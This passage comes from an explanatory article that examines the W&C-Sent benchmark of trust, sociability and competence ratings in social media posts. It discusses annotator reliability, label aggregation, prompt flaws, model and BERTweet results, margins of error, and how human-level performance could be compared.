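Alpha can also be low because the posts differ little from one another. Removing the extreme posts, 1 and 4, from the invented table lowers D₀ from 2.33 to 2.0, so the annotators disagree slightly less about the posts that remain. But alpha drops from 0.68 to 0.50, because Dₑ falls proportionally more, from 7.2 to 4.0. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* reports a severe case with a related measure. Two AI raters gave some of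 the medical systems scores near the maximum, which left almost no variation between cases, and the reliability of their scores fell to around zero or below.

Posts about Trump and Clinton include a lot of extreme abuse and some devotion, whereas many posts about women are arguments about policy. Some of the gap between politicians and groups may therefore reflect the choice of posts. Ayesh and colleagues released the individual ratings, so anyone can help settle this by comparing D₀ across targets.

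Sample size explains less. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cites advice to use at least 30 varied items and three raters for the intraclass correlation, a similar measure. The 36 pairs for nonreligious people and the 40 for environmentalists barely meet that standard, so their alphas are imprecise. But imprecision could raise an alpha as easily as lower it, and a small sample can't explain the alpha for women, which is based on 313 pairs.

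Whatever the cause, the ratings are least reliable for the targets that matter most to research on stereotypes. Suppose a trait has an alpha of 0.30 for some group and five people rate each post. The average rating then has a reliability of about 0.68, compared with 0.91 for trust in Trump. A model that read both kinds of post equally well would appear to make more mistakes about the group because the ratings used to score the model are noisier, and a researcher could mistake that difference for bias.

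Random disagreements between annotators will largely cancel out in the mean score of 313 posts about women, but averaging will not remove a stereotype that most annotators share and read into the posts.

### Turning several ratings into one label

Ayesh and colleagues used Mohammad's cut-offs to turn each pair's mean rating into a label. Means between -0.5 and +0.5 are neutral, those from 0.5 to below 1.5 are "slight", those from 1.5 to below 2.5 are "moderate", and those of 2.5 or more are "high". The same bands apply to negative means, with the signs reversed.

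They also tried a majority vote, which ignores how strong each rating is and counts only how many are negative, zero or positive. The most common kind decides the coarse label, and if positive and negative ratings are equally common, the label is neutral.

The two methods can give different labels to the same ratings. For example, six annotators might rate the competence of a candidate in a post that says, "She'll do anything to win." Three think the writer sees her as formidable and give +3, +2 and +2. The other three think the writer sees her as desperate and give -1 each. The mean is 4/6, or 0.67, which counts as slight competence, but the vote is tied, so the majority method labels the post neutral. If a seventh annotator also gives -1, both labels change, because the mean falls to 0.43, which counts as neutral, and the vote becomes four to three for low competence.

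Averaging gives strong impressions more weight than faint ones, but this means one person who likes extreme answers can move the result. A majority vote is less sensitive to such raters, but it treats "slightly incompetent" and "extremely incompetent" as the same answer. The best description of the six ratings is that readers took the post in two different ways, and neither method records this.

In W&C-Sent, the high and low votes tied in 251 of the 4,899 sets of ratings (about 5 per cent), and the label became neutral. Almost half of the ties (48.6 per cent) were about competence, and the rest were split about evenly between sociability and trust. Only 352 of the paper's coarse labels are neutral, and according to an appendix the coarse labels come from the majority vote. If so, about seven in ten neutral labels result from a tie rather than from agreement among raters that the post contains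 nothing about the trait.

If a post is labelled neutral because annotators split evenly, a model that answers "high" gets the item wrong, although half of the annotators could have given the same answer. It would be fairer to mark tied items as disputed or leave them out of the test.

The choice of method also changes the distribution of labels across the whole dataset. Neutral was the most common label overall when Ayesh and colleagues sorted the means into seven bands, but it is the rarest in the count of three coarse labels. The same ratings could therefore give quite different estimates of how often these posts express a judgement of competence.

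### Keeping the individual ratings

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a single label. Their approach, called perspectivism, treats disagreement between annotators as information about how different people read a text. They keep every rating, along with some facts about the person who gave it, and may train models to predict each annotator's answers instead of an average. According to the review of earlier work in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), such models do about as well as models trained on majority labels, sometimes better, and capture more of the uncertainty in human judgement.

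*P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026), a dataset of social media comments, follows this approach and includes much more information about its annotators than W&C-Sent does. The researchers took 2,000 comments each from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit and recruited 543 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific. Each person read 50 comments and marked which of ten kinds of social meaning were present, including trust, support, power and conflict. Three comments appeared twice to check whether people gave consistent answers. The annotators also gave their age, gender, education, ethnicity and politics, and took a ten-question personality test. The dataset contains 28,775 annotations, nearly five per comment.

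In P1SCO, trust means a willingness to rely on someone, and annotators mark whether a comment contains it, without naming a target or choosing a score. These ratings therefore can't replace those in W&C-Sent, but they are useful here for testing whether annotators' backgrounds explain their disagreements.

Readers' characteristics explain some of the differences in how they label comments. Men marked an average of 1.83 meanings per comment and women 1.70, and the two groups favoured different labels. In one Instagram comment, men saw romance and fun, while women saw status, similarity and fun. But the demographic effects were modest, and the correlations with personality were small. The platform a comment came from made more difference than anything about the reader. Cercas Curry and colleagues conclude that people from similar backgrounds agree more, but their figures are mixed. For the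 "support" label on YouTube, for example, agreement was 0.51 overall, 0.52 among women and 0.47 among men.

Their results for trust also depend heavily on the measure of agreement. Average agreement between pairs of annotators, which they report as Cohen's kappa, was between 0.59 and 0.77 on the three platforms. Krippendorff's alpha for the same labels was between 0.02 and 0.06, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. Few comments received the trust label, so two people could agree most of the time by not using it. Cohen's kappa is supposed to correct for that, so the size of the gap is odd. The alphas are probably the better guide, and they suggest that people rarely agreed on which comments expressed trust.

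Low agreement of this kind may reflect different perspectives, but it may also occur because some annotators were tired or misunderstood the definition. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) makes this point about judgements of how sentences relate to each other, and mentions a proposal to collect explanations from annotators so that researchers can separate mistakes from real differences. W&C-Sent has an optional comment box under each post that could serve this purpose if enough people used it.

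Another difficulty in applying perspectivism to W&C-Sent is that its annotators had to judge the writer's opinion, which is usually definite. A Clinton supporter who rates an accusation of lying as mild because she thinks the accusation is false has made a mistake. The case for keeping such ratings is weaker than if the researchers had asked annotators for their own opinions of Clinton.

Many posts, though, don't contain enough information to determine what the writer thinks. According to the guidelines, the writer of the "women suck" post might be a woman, and annotators can decide whether that changes the scores. Both readings are reasonable, and an average of their scores may match neither. Keeping the individual ratings preserves both readings and takes almost no extra work, and researchers who need a single score can still compute one.

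In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of perspectivist model, which predict individual annotators' ratings, on a large collection of datasets with ordered rating scales. The models did better on annotators who tended to agree with others, and having more ratings from a person did not significantly help. The models therefore do worst on people with unusual readings, who are the main reason for keeping individual ratings.

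## Running language models on the benchmark

Ayesh and colleagues ran six language models on W&C-Sent and compared them with three simpler systems. They held back a fifth of the pairs, about 327, for the test and used another fifth to choose settings. They put all pairs that share a text in the same part. Otherwise the post about getting Obama out of the White House could have appeared in the training data with Trump as its target and in the test with Obama as its target, and a trained system could have scored points just because it had already seen the post.

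### The prompts

Each prompt begins with a system message, a standing instruction that tells the model to act as "a professional language analyst and sociologist". Ayesh and colleagues included definitions of sarcasm, irony and hyperbole in the message because models had taken sarcastic posts literally in pilot tests. The message also warns that a hashtag may only be there to help people find the post, and tells the model to judge only the named target, even if the post attacks or praises others.

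The question repeats the definition of the trait and the example words from the annotators' guidelines, then gives the possible labels, the post and the target. Each prompt covers one trait, as each annotator's questionnaire did, partly because models can do worse when a prompt contains too much. The model has to write a reason before the label. Language models generate each piece of text based on what comes before it, so a reason can only influence the label if it comes first.

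Each trait has four versions of the prompt. Two ask for one of seven fine labels, such as "slight distrust", and two ask for one of three coarse labels. In each pair, one prompt is zero-shot, with no worked examples, and the other is few-shot, with eight or nine examples for the fine labels and five for the coarse ones.

Several of the examples come from the annotators' guidelines, including the debatable +3 for trust in the post about sending songs to a friend. One of the new examples gives its target, the French president Emmanuel Macron, +1 for sociability, although its text doesn't mention him. The text says that the struggle to end LGBT discrimination is far from finished despite a supreme court ruling. The example contradicts the system message's instruction not to add information that isn't in the text.

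The coarse prompts have flaws that may have lowered the models' scores. The sociability prompt begins by asking for "the degree of trust". The competence prompt uses "negative competence" as its label for incompetence, but a few lines later it describes a villain or a dictator as having "negative" competence, which counts as high competence. The prompt explains the label in brackets, but a model could still easily, and understandably, pick the wrong label for a post about a powerful villain.

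It is also unclear which prompt wording produced the coarse scores. In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Ayesh and colleagues printed coarse prompts with instructions to give only a label. The prompts in the final version also include an instruction to give a one-sentence reason, but the four models in both versions have identical coarse scores.

### The models and the baselines

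Three are small models that anyone can download: Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and Qwen3 with 4 billion. The other three, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 Chat, are available only through the company.

The simplest baseline gives every post the most common label. A second baseline uses regression on word frequencies, giving more weight to words that are frequent in a post but rare in the collection. It does not use word order. If this second baseline scored as well as the language models, the benchmark would be testing little more than vocabulary.

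The third baseline is BERTweet, which Ayesh and colleagues fine-tuned separately for each trait. For the fine labels, they trained it to predict a number between -3 and +3 and rounded the result. Training on the annotators' mean score worked better than training on the median. With the mean, the model's predictions had rank correlations with the human scores of 0.77 for trust, 0.78 for sociability and 0.63 for competence, compared with 0.44, 0.43 and 0.35 for word frequencies, so word order and context evidently matter a good deal in these posts. The model's predictions were off by an average of 0.81 points for trust, 0.66 for sociability and 0.83 for competence.

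### How the scores work

Accuracy is the share of the model's labels that exactly match the human label. On the fine scale, Ayesh and colleagues also report within-one accuracy, the share of labels that are at most one step from the human label.

| Post | Human label | Model's label | Steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2 | -2 | 0 |
| 2 | -2 | -1 | 1 |
| 3 | -1 | -1 | 0 |
| 4 | -1 | -2 | 1 |
| 5 | +2 | -1 | 3 |

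Two labels match, so accuracy is 0.40. Four are at most one step away, so within-one accuracy is 0.80.

F1 is a score for each label separately. It combines precision (P), the share of the model's uses of a label that were correct, with recall (R), the share of the posts with that label that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model labelled two posts -2 and was right about one of them. People had also labelled two posts -2, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. For -1, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.40. The model never used +2, so its F1 for that label is 0. Macro F1, the plain average of the three scores, is 0.30. Weighted F1, which counts each label in proportion to how many posts people gave it, is 0.36.

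The same answers look much better on coarse labels. People labelled four posts low and one high, and the model labelled all five low, so its accuracy is 0.80. Its macro F1 is only 0.44 because it missed the one high post. A wide gap between accuracy and macro F1 often means that a system does poorly on a rare label.

Ayesh and colleagues seem to mix two kinds of average in their F1 column, so accuracy is the safer basis for comparing systems. They describe the F1 scores as weighted, but many can't be, because weighted recall always equals accuracy. For example, GPT-4o's zero-shot recall for trust on the fine labels is 0.50, but its accuracy is 0.43. The majority baseline's scores do fit a weighted average.

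### The results

The table gives accuracy on the test pairs, always in the order trust, sociability, competence. The language models' scores are for zero-shot prompts.

| System | Exact fine label | Within one step | Coarse label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 0.22 / 0.26 / 0.24 | 0.58 / 0.67 / 0.60 | about 0.58 / 0.62 / 0.47 |
| Word frequencies | 0.30 / 0.31 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.70 / 0.62 | not reported |
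| Fine-tuned BERTweet | 0.35 / 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.83 / 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.79 / 0.81 / 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 / 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.86 / 0.80 / 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 / 0.31 / 0.28 | 0.87 / 0.83 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.83 / 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.27 / 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.60 / 0.52 / 0.37 | 0.78 / 0.74 / 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.36 / 0.34 / 0.22 | 0.78 / 0.82 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.69 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 | 0.32 / 0.35 / 0.22 | 0.78 / 0.81 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.74 / 0.64 |
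| Qwen2.5 | 0.27 / 0.20 / 0.22 | 0.72 / 0.69 / 0.59 | 0.62 / 0.47 / 0.47 |

Every system got fewer than half of the fine labels right on each trait. GPT-4o did best on trust, and fine-tuned BERTweet did best on sociability and competence. How poor these results are depends on how well a person would match the average of other people's ratings. GPT-4o's errors were usually small, and for trust and sociability more than nine in ten of its labels were within one step of the human label.

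Within-one accuracy overstates how well every system does, though. A label near the middle of the scale is within one step of three of the seven labels, and even the baseline that ignores the post gets between 0.58 and 0.67. GPT-4o scores far above that baseline. GPT-4o-mini scores below it on sociability and competence, and Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 score below it on competence.

Ayesh and colleagues give no majority baseline for the coarse labels, where it matters most. In the whole dataset, "low" makes up 57.9 per cent of the labels for trust, 62.0 per cent for sociability and 47.3 per cent for competence, so a program that always answered "low" would score roughly 0.58, 0.62 and 0.47 on the test. GPT-4o's 0.86 for trust is well above that baseline, cutting the errors from about 42 per cent to 14 per cent. GPT-5.2's 0.49 for competence is hardly better than always answering "low", and Qwen2.5's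 0.47 for sociability is clearly worse.

GPT-4o-mini has the oddest scores. For competence, it chose the right one of seven fine labels only 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 14 per cent for random guessing, but it got 53 per cent of the coarse labels right. It could often tell praise from criticism but misjudged how strong it was, perhaps because it chose extreme labels too readily.

Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, also found that models matched the direction of human judgements better than their strength, using a different task. People had rated how competent, likeable or pedantic a speaker seemed after telling an insurance agent or a friend that a bicycle cost "$500" or "about $500". The precise figure made the speaker seem more competent, especially in the insurance claim. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reproduced the direction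 of every effect that was significant among people. But with a plain prompt they misjudged the size of the effects by an average of 39, 54 and 148 per cent respectively. GPT-4o-mini had the smallest average error, so its trouble with the fine labels in W&C-Sent can't be a general inability to use a seven-point scale.

### Does BERTweet read competence better?

BERTweet's largest lead is on coarse competence, where it scored 0.74 and GPT-4o scored 0.63. BERTweet is far smaller and older than GPT-4o, and Ayesh and colleagues take the result as a sign that fine-tuning on good data can be more effective than relying on a large language model. But the comparison is not quite fair, because BERTweet was trained on nearly a thousand pairs and could learn from them how often each label occurs. The language models had to rely on the prompt, which includes an instruction to answer "neutral" when a post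 doesn't express the trait.

That difference matters because neutral labels are rare in the coarse data. Only 9.9 per cent of the competence labels are neutral, so a system that never answered "neutral" could still get about 90 per cent right. BERTweet seems to have come close to doing this. Its macro F1 for competence is 0.50, which is what it would get by scoring 0.75 on both low and high and zero on neutral. The score was this low even though Ayesh and colleagues gave mistakes on rare labels more weight during training.

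GPT-5.2 apparently made the opposite mistake, answering neutral too often. The appendix has an extra, unlabelled figure of 0.86 for its zero-shot competence score. This is almost certainly within-one accuracy on the coarse scale, which counts an answer as wrong only if it confuses low with high. If so, GPT-5.2 confused low with high on 14 per cent of the pairs, and on another 37 per cent exactly one of the two labels, the model's or the human's, was neutral. Since only about a tenth of the human labels are neutral, GPT-5.2 must have answered neutral on at least a quarter of the pairs when the human label was low or high.

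Whether those answers count as wrong depends partly on how the ratings are turned into labels. Sorting the mean ratings into bands produces 981 neutral labels, compared with 352 from the majority vote. When Ayesh and colleagues trained and tested BERTweet on labels from the means, its accuracy fell to 74.9 per cent for trust, 72.2 per cent for sociability and 57.8 per cent for competence. They don't report the language models' accuracy on these labels. GPT-5.2 might do considerably better on labels that include more neutrals, and BERTweet's lead on competence could shrink or disappear.

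On the fine labels, which do come from the means, BERTweet and GPT-4o score almost the same on competence (0.36 and 0.34). Fine-tuning a small model can clearly match these annotators' labels with little compute, which is enough for many uses. There is much weaker evidence that BERTweet is better than GPT-4o at interpreting judgements of competence.

### Which differences are larger than chance?

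A different random choice of 327 pairs would have given somewhat different scores. The usual 95 per cent margin of error for an accuracy p measured on n items is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 0.40 on 327 pairs, the margin is 0.053, or about 5 points, and near 0.80 it is about 4 points. Ayesh and colleagues report no margins, which is common. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, argues that researchers have largely treated test scores as exact measurements and that many standard language test sets are too small for the differences people claim to find.

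Comparing two systems takes slightly more care because both answered the same posts. If a post is hard for both of them, it lowers both scores and tells us nothing about which is better. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends working with the difference on each question. For each post, d is 1 if only the first system was right, -1 if only the second was, and 0 otherwise. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the standard error of the gap is then

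√(Var(d) / n)

and the margin is again 1.96 times that.

The results don't show whether GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 reads trust better. GPT-4o leads in exact labels by 2 percentage points, or about seven posts, which is less than the likely margin of error. If GPT-4o alone was right on 15 per cent of the posts and GPT-5.2 alone on 13 per cent, the margin would be 5.7 points. Even if the two models were right on almost the same posts, with figures of 5 and 3 per cent, it would be 3.1 points.

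Several other first-place rankings are just as uncertain. On the fine labels, BERTweet leads GPT-4o by 2 points on both sociability and competence. On coarse sociability, GPT-5.2, BERTweet and GPT-4o are within 3 points of one another. GPT-4o's 5-point lead over GPT-5.2 on coarse trust is borderline, and the models' answers to individual posts could settle it. Ayesh and colleagues also compare fifteen sets of fine scores for each trait, so the highest score is probably partly due to luck.

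Larger gaps are less likely to be due to chance. GPT-4o beat GPT-5.2 by 14 points on coarse competence and by 13 on exact labels for sociability. The margins of error are only 7 or 8 points, even without correcting for shared posts, so the newer model did do worse than the older one on these prompts. BERTweet's 11-point lead over GPT-4o on coarse competence is also too large to be chance, although making the labels differently could change it.

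These margins are probably a little too narrow. Some test pairs share a text, such as those that pair the same post with Trump and with Obama, and a model that misunderstands the post may get both wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends treating related questions as clusters, which usually widens the margin. The models' answers can also vary from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research which found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small. Neither the margins nor clustering accounts for the noise in the human labels, which is worst for competence.

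### Do worked examples help?

Ayesh and colleagues' scores for the fine labels don't support their claim that few-shot prompts "consistently underperform" zero-shot ones. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained or lost with worked examples.

| Model | Fine: trust | Fine: sociability | Fine: competence | Coarse: trust | Coarse: sociability | Coarse: competence |
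|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | -4 | -6 | -10 | -9 | -8 | -3 |
| GPT-5.2 | -1 | +9 | -1 | -3 | -4 | -3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | -7 | +11 | +13 | -8 | -12 | -6 |
| Gemma 3 | +2 | -3 | +13 | -2 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 | -2 | -4 | +3 | -7 | -7 | +3 |
| Qwen2.5 | +8 | +5 | +8 | -1 | -13 | +9 |

On the fine labels, accuracy with examples rose in nine of the eighteen comparisons and fell in the other nine, with an average gain of about 2 points. Ayesh and colleagues support their claim by listing only the nine cases in which accuracy fell. They are mostly right about the coarse labels, where accuracy fell in fourteen comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in one, with an average loss of 4 points. GPT-4o was the only model that did worse with examples in all six of its comparisons.

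The word "consistently" may come from the first version of the paper, where it would have been more accurate. In that version, Ayesh and colleagues tested four models and used five examples in the fine prompts, which for trust covered only the labels +3, 0 and -3. Few-shot accuracy was lower than zero-shot accuracy in nine of twelve comparisons, equal in two and higher in one. The final version has examples for all seven labels, and with these the few-shot scores of the same four models rose in nine of the twelve cases. Gemma 3's score on competence rose from 0.16 to 0.35, a bigger difference than most of those between models. Scores on this benchmark depend on the prompt as well as the model, and other prompts might well change the ranking.

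On the fine labels, the models that did worst zero-shot gained most from examples. All six zero-shot scores below 0.25 rose when examples were added, probably because the examples showed these models what counts as slight, moderate or high. But the few-shot prompts for fine labels also limit the model's reason to one sentence, while the zero-shot prompts set no limit, so some of the changes in either direction could come from the shorter reasons.

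In the final paper, both kinds of coarse prompt have the one-sentence limit, so the comparison should be fairer if those prompts produced the scores. The examples themselves may have caused some of the few-shot errors. Two of the five coarse examples for trust are neutral, but only 6 per cent of the labels in the dataset are. Ayesh and colleagues looked at few-shot answers that were badly wrong and found that most were neutral.

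In Mühlenbernd's study, the effect of a worked example also depended on the model. The example showed how to compare what the speaker said with what they could have said instead. With it, GPT-4o-mini's average error in the size of the effects fell from 39 to 35 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 54 to 72 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 148 to 209 per cent. A plain instruction to consider what the speaker might know and want reduced Claude Sonnet 4's error to 31 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to 85 per cent. Anyone using a language model to rate traits should probably try an instruction like this before spending time on examples, and in either case check the results against human ratings of their own texts.

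### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published results on W&C-Sent for a model newer than GPT-5.2. Ayesh and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, three of which are small enough to run on a good home computer. They included no Claude or Gemini model, and say that cost and space limited their choice, so the scores don't measure what the best current models can do. Newer models may not be better at this task, since GPT-5.2 failed to beat GPT-4o on most measures.

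The nearest evidence on a wider range of models comes from *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 34 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI to read profiles of 12 invented students and rate how likeable and easy to get on with each one seemed, which is close to sociability. They designed four profiles to be socially attractive, four mixed and four unattractive. Every model gave the attractive group the highest average rating and the unattractive group the lowest. The models also agreed closely on the order of the individual profiles, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 between pairs of models.

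The models agreed much less about the numbers. On a scale from 1 to 7, one model gave the 12 profiles an average of 3.87 and another gave them 5.09. When 198 people rated shorter versions of six of the profiles, they put the three groups in the same order as the models did, but the models' ratings were more extreme at both ends. Models like these could do well on coarse labels and still get many of the fine ones wrong.

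Mahmud and colleagues also ran every model three times, and the ratings barely changed between runs, so using one run per prompt may be less of a problem for W&C-Sent than the size of its test set. But their profiles were much easier to rate, because each describes a person's character plainly and at length, while a post in W&C-Sent may express contempt in a single joke about unicorns.

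## Comparing models with human annotators

Ayesh and colleagues conclude that language models "struggle to capture subtle social cues". Their main evidence is that no model got half of the fine labels right. But the posts may be hard for anyone to label, and Ayesh and colleagues don't report how well a single human annotator would have done. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) explain in *ALTRA-TEST* that people disagree with the majority label too, so even a person would not score perfectly, and that it is hard to say whether a model's score is good or poor without knowing a person's score.

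The nearest human figure to compare with GPT-4o's is the agreement between two annotators, which is 62.8 per cent for coarse sociability labels. GPT-4o matched 80 per cent of the pooled labels, which combine all the annotators' ratings of a post. A pooled label is easier to match than another individual's because pooling cancels out some of each annotator's odd choices, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that GPT-4o does much better than a person. Suppose two annotators each match the pooled label on 80 per cent of posts and make their mistakes independently. Both match it on 64 per cent of posts (0.8 × 0.8). Both miss it on 4 per cent, and on some of those they choose the same wrong label. They therefore agree on 64 to 68 per cent of posts, although each is as accurate as GPT-4o.

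### How high a correlation could go

Reliability sets a limit on how closely any prediction can correlate with the published scores. Each score is the average of only a few ratings, so it contains some noise. Even a perfect predictor, one that knew the average an unlimited number of annotators would give, could not predict this noise. Reliability is the share of the variation in the scores that isn't noise, and the perfect predictor's correlation with the scores is its square root. With the Spearman-Brown correction for a split-half correlation r, the ceiling is

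√(2r / (1 + r))

A lower standard is the correlation that one annotator from outside the panel would reach. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) gives a formula for this correlation, which is the square root of the product of one rating's reliability and the average's reliability. For ratings of how fluently language learners speak, the formula predicted 0.60, and single raters reached 0.62. The ceiling for a perfect model was 0.99, so the two standards can be far apart.

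The next table applies both formulas to W&C-Sent, using Krippendorff's alpha as the reliability of one rating. BERTweet's correlations come from the test pairs.

| Trait | Reliability of the average | Ceiling for any predictor | Expected for one annotator | Fine-tuned BERTweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Sociability | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Competence | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

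BERTweet scores well below the ceiling on all three traits, so there is room for a better model, especially on competence. But it scores above the estimate for a single annotator on each trait. Its lead on trust could be due to chance, while its leads on sociability and competence are too large for that.

Ayesh and colleagues trained BERTweet to predict the mean rating, so its predictions don't include one person's quirks. A noise-free prediction can easily beat a noisy human measurement, so BERTweet's result doesn't mean that it understands the posts better than people do. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), one model's predictions about ideology correlated at 0.47 with the results from half of the respondents, while the two halves correlated with each other at 0.35.

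These estimates are approximate. The correction and the square root are both inexact for rank correlations, the kind reported for BERTweet. They also assume equal noise for every post, although some posts have four ratings and others seven. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling for datasets where noise varies between items, which would suit W&C-Sent better. Sampling noise can also occasionally lift a model above either standard, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) warns.

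Collecting 20 ratings per post would raise the ceiling for competence from 0.85 to about 0.95. The ceiling was lower in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), where people rated how safe streets looked in images. A single rating there had a reliability of only 0.138, and a model's expected correlation could not exceed 0.74.

Ayesh and colleagues published no correlations for the language models, so GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 can't be compared with these ceilings. But the same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how well a perfect predictor would do on the fine labels. Trust scores have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, judging by the figures Ayesh and colleagues give for about half of the pairs. With a reliability of 0.86, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points (1.9 × √0.14). Most of the seven labels cover a band only one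 point wide, so this noise often moves a score into the next band. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large for every post, a perfect predictor would give the exact label only about half the time. The result is similar for the other two traits.

The models' scores, all below 50 per cent, are therefore much weaker evidence of poor reading than they seem. GPT-4o's 43 per cent for trust is not far from the highest score possible with these labels. The estimate of that maximum may be a little low, because annotators probably agree more about the most extreme posts, but even a perfect predictor would be unlikely to score 80 or 90 per cent.

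### What one annotator might score

For the coarse labels, the published agreement between pairs of annotators gives an estimate of how often one person matches the pooled label. Assume that every annotator matches it at the same rate p on every post, and that their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both match the label or when both miss it in the same way. If everyone who misses a post's label chooses the same wrong one, agreement is

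p² + (1 − p)²

If the mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels, agreement is

p² + (1 − p)² / 2

Solving these for p gives the ranges in the table. The models' scores are for zero-shot prompts.

| Trait | Two annotators agree | One annotator matches the pooled label (estimate) | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | BERTweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 62.8% | 75–78% | 86% | 81% | 79% |
| Sociability | 62.8% | 75–78% | 80% | 83% | 81% |
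| Competence | 52.2% | 60–69% | 63% | 49% | 74% |

GPT-4o scores clearly above the range for a single annotator on trust, only slightly above it on sociability, by less than the margin of error, and within it on competence. GPT-5.2 scores above the range on trust and sociability but far below it on competence. The claim that models struggle therefore fits GPT-5.2's results on competence, but is hard to defend for GPT-4o on trust.

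Posts certainly aren't all equally hard, and assuming that they are makes the human figures too high. Suppose annotators match the label 95 per cent of the time on half of the posts and 45 per cent of the time on the other half, with their mistakes split evenly. They would still agree with each other on about 63 per cent of posts, but would match the pooled label on only 70 per cent. The estimate falls as the posts differ more in difficulty, but it can't fall below the agreement figure. The widest plausible range for the human figures is therefore 63 to 78 per cent for trust and sociability and 52 to 69 per cent for competence. Lower human figures make the models look better by comparison.

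Comparing annotators with a label they helped make would have the opposite effect, because each annotator's own rating is a fifth of the pooled label on a post with five ratings. A comparison that is fair to the model has to remove that rating from the label first. The individual ratings are public, so a short program could do this and replace these estimates with a measurement.

### Leaving one annotator out

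Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this idea into a formal test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. At least three people label the same items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person's label or the model's is closer to the other people's labels. In an invented example, four annotators rate the trust in a post and a model rates it -2.

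| Annotator set aside | Own rating | Average of the other three | Annotator's distance from it | Model's distance from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -3 | -1.33 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| B | -2 | -1.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | -2 | -1.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| D | 0 | -2.33 | 2.33 | 0.33 |

The model does better than annotators A and D and ties with B and C. Over many posts, the researcher counts how often the model does at least as well as A and how often A does at least as well as the model. In *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), for example, these rates were 0.932 for a model and 0.851 for one of three graduate students. They add up to more than 1 because a tie counts for both.

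The researcher then uses a statistical test to check whether the model's rate is reliably at least as high as the person's rate minus a margin. The margin, 0.10 for crowd workers and 0.20 for experts, allows for the model's lower cost. The researcher repeats the procedure for every annotator, and the model passes overall if it meets this standard for at least half of them.

This test works best when a few people have each labelled many items. In W&C-Sent, between 70 and 78 contributors per trait shared 1,633 pairs, so each person rated roughly 80 to 160 pairs, of which only 17 to 33 would be test pairs. Omar and colleagues apply the older test only where each annotator has labelled at least 30 of the items, and most W&C-Sent contributors would have labelled fewer test pairs than that. Prompted models don't need training data, so a researcher could run them on the whole dataset instead of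 only the test pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 annotators rated just ten pairs each. This was too little data for the individual tests to be informative, so the paper reports how often the model did at least as well as the person across all annotators and items.

Omar and colleagues designed ALTRA-TEST for datasets like this one. It needs at least three human ratings per item but doesn't require the same people to rate every item, or even a record of who gave which rating. The procedure is as follows:

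1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing the same item to come up more than once, and draw three human ratings for each.
2. Make a second copy of this panel in which the model's rating replaces one of the three human ratings for each item.
3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the human panel and for the mixed panel.
4. Check whether alpha fell by less than the margin, and repeat with new samples (300 times in their experiments).

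The model passes if the loss is smaller than the margin in at least about 95 per cent of the samples. With three ratings per item, the recommended margin is

0.1 × (1 − α)

where α is the agreement of the human panel. For trust in W&C-Sent, alpha is 0.60, so the margin is 0.04 and the mixed panel's agreement may fall to 0.56. For sociability it may fall from 0.50 to 0.45, and for competence from 0.30 to 0.23.

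About 100 items are often enough for the test, so the fifth of W&C-Sent set aside for testing is large enough for an overall result on each trait. The test's results also seem sensible. One set of images that Omar and colleagues used has independent correct labels, which most subjective tasks lack. On those images, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

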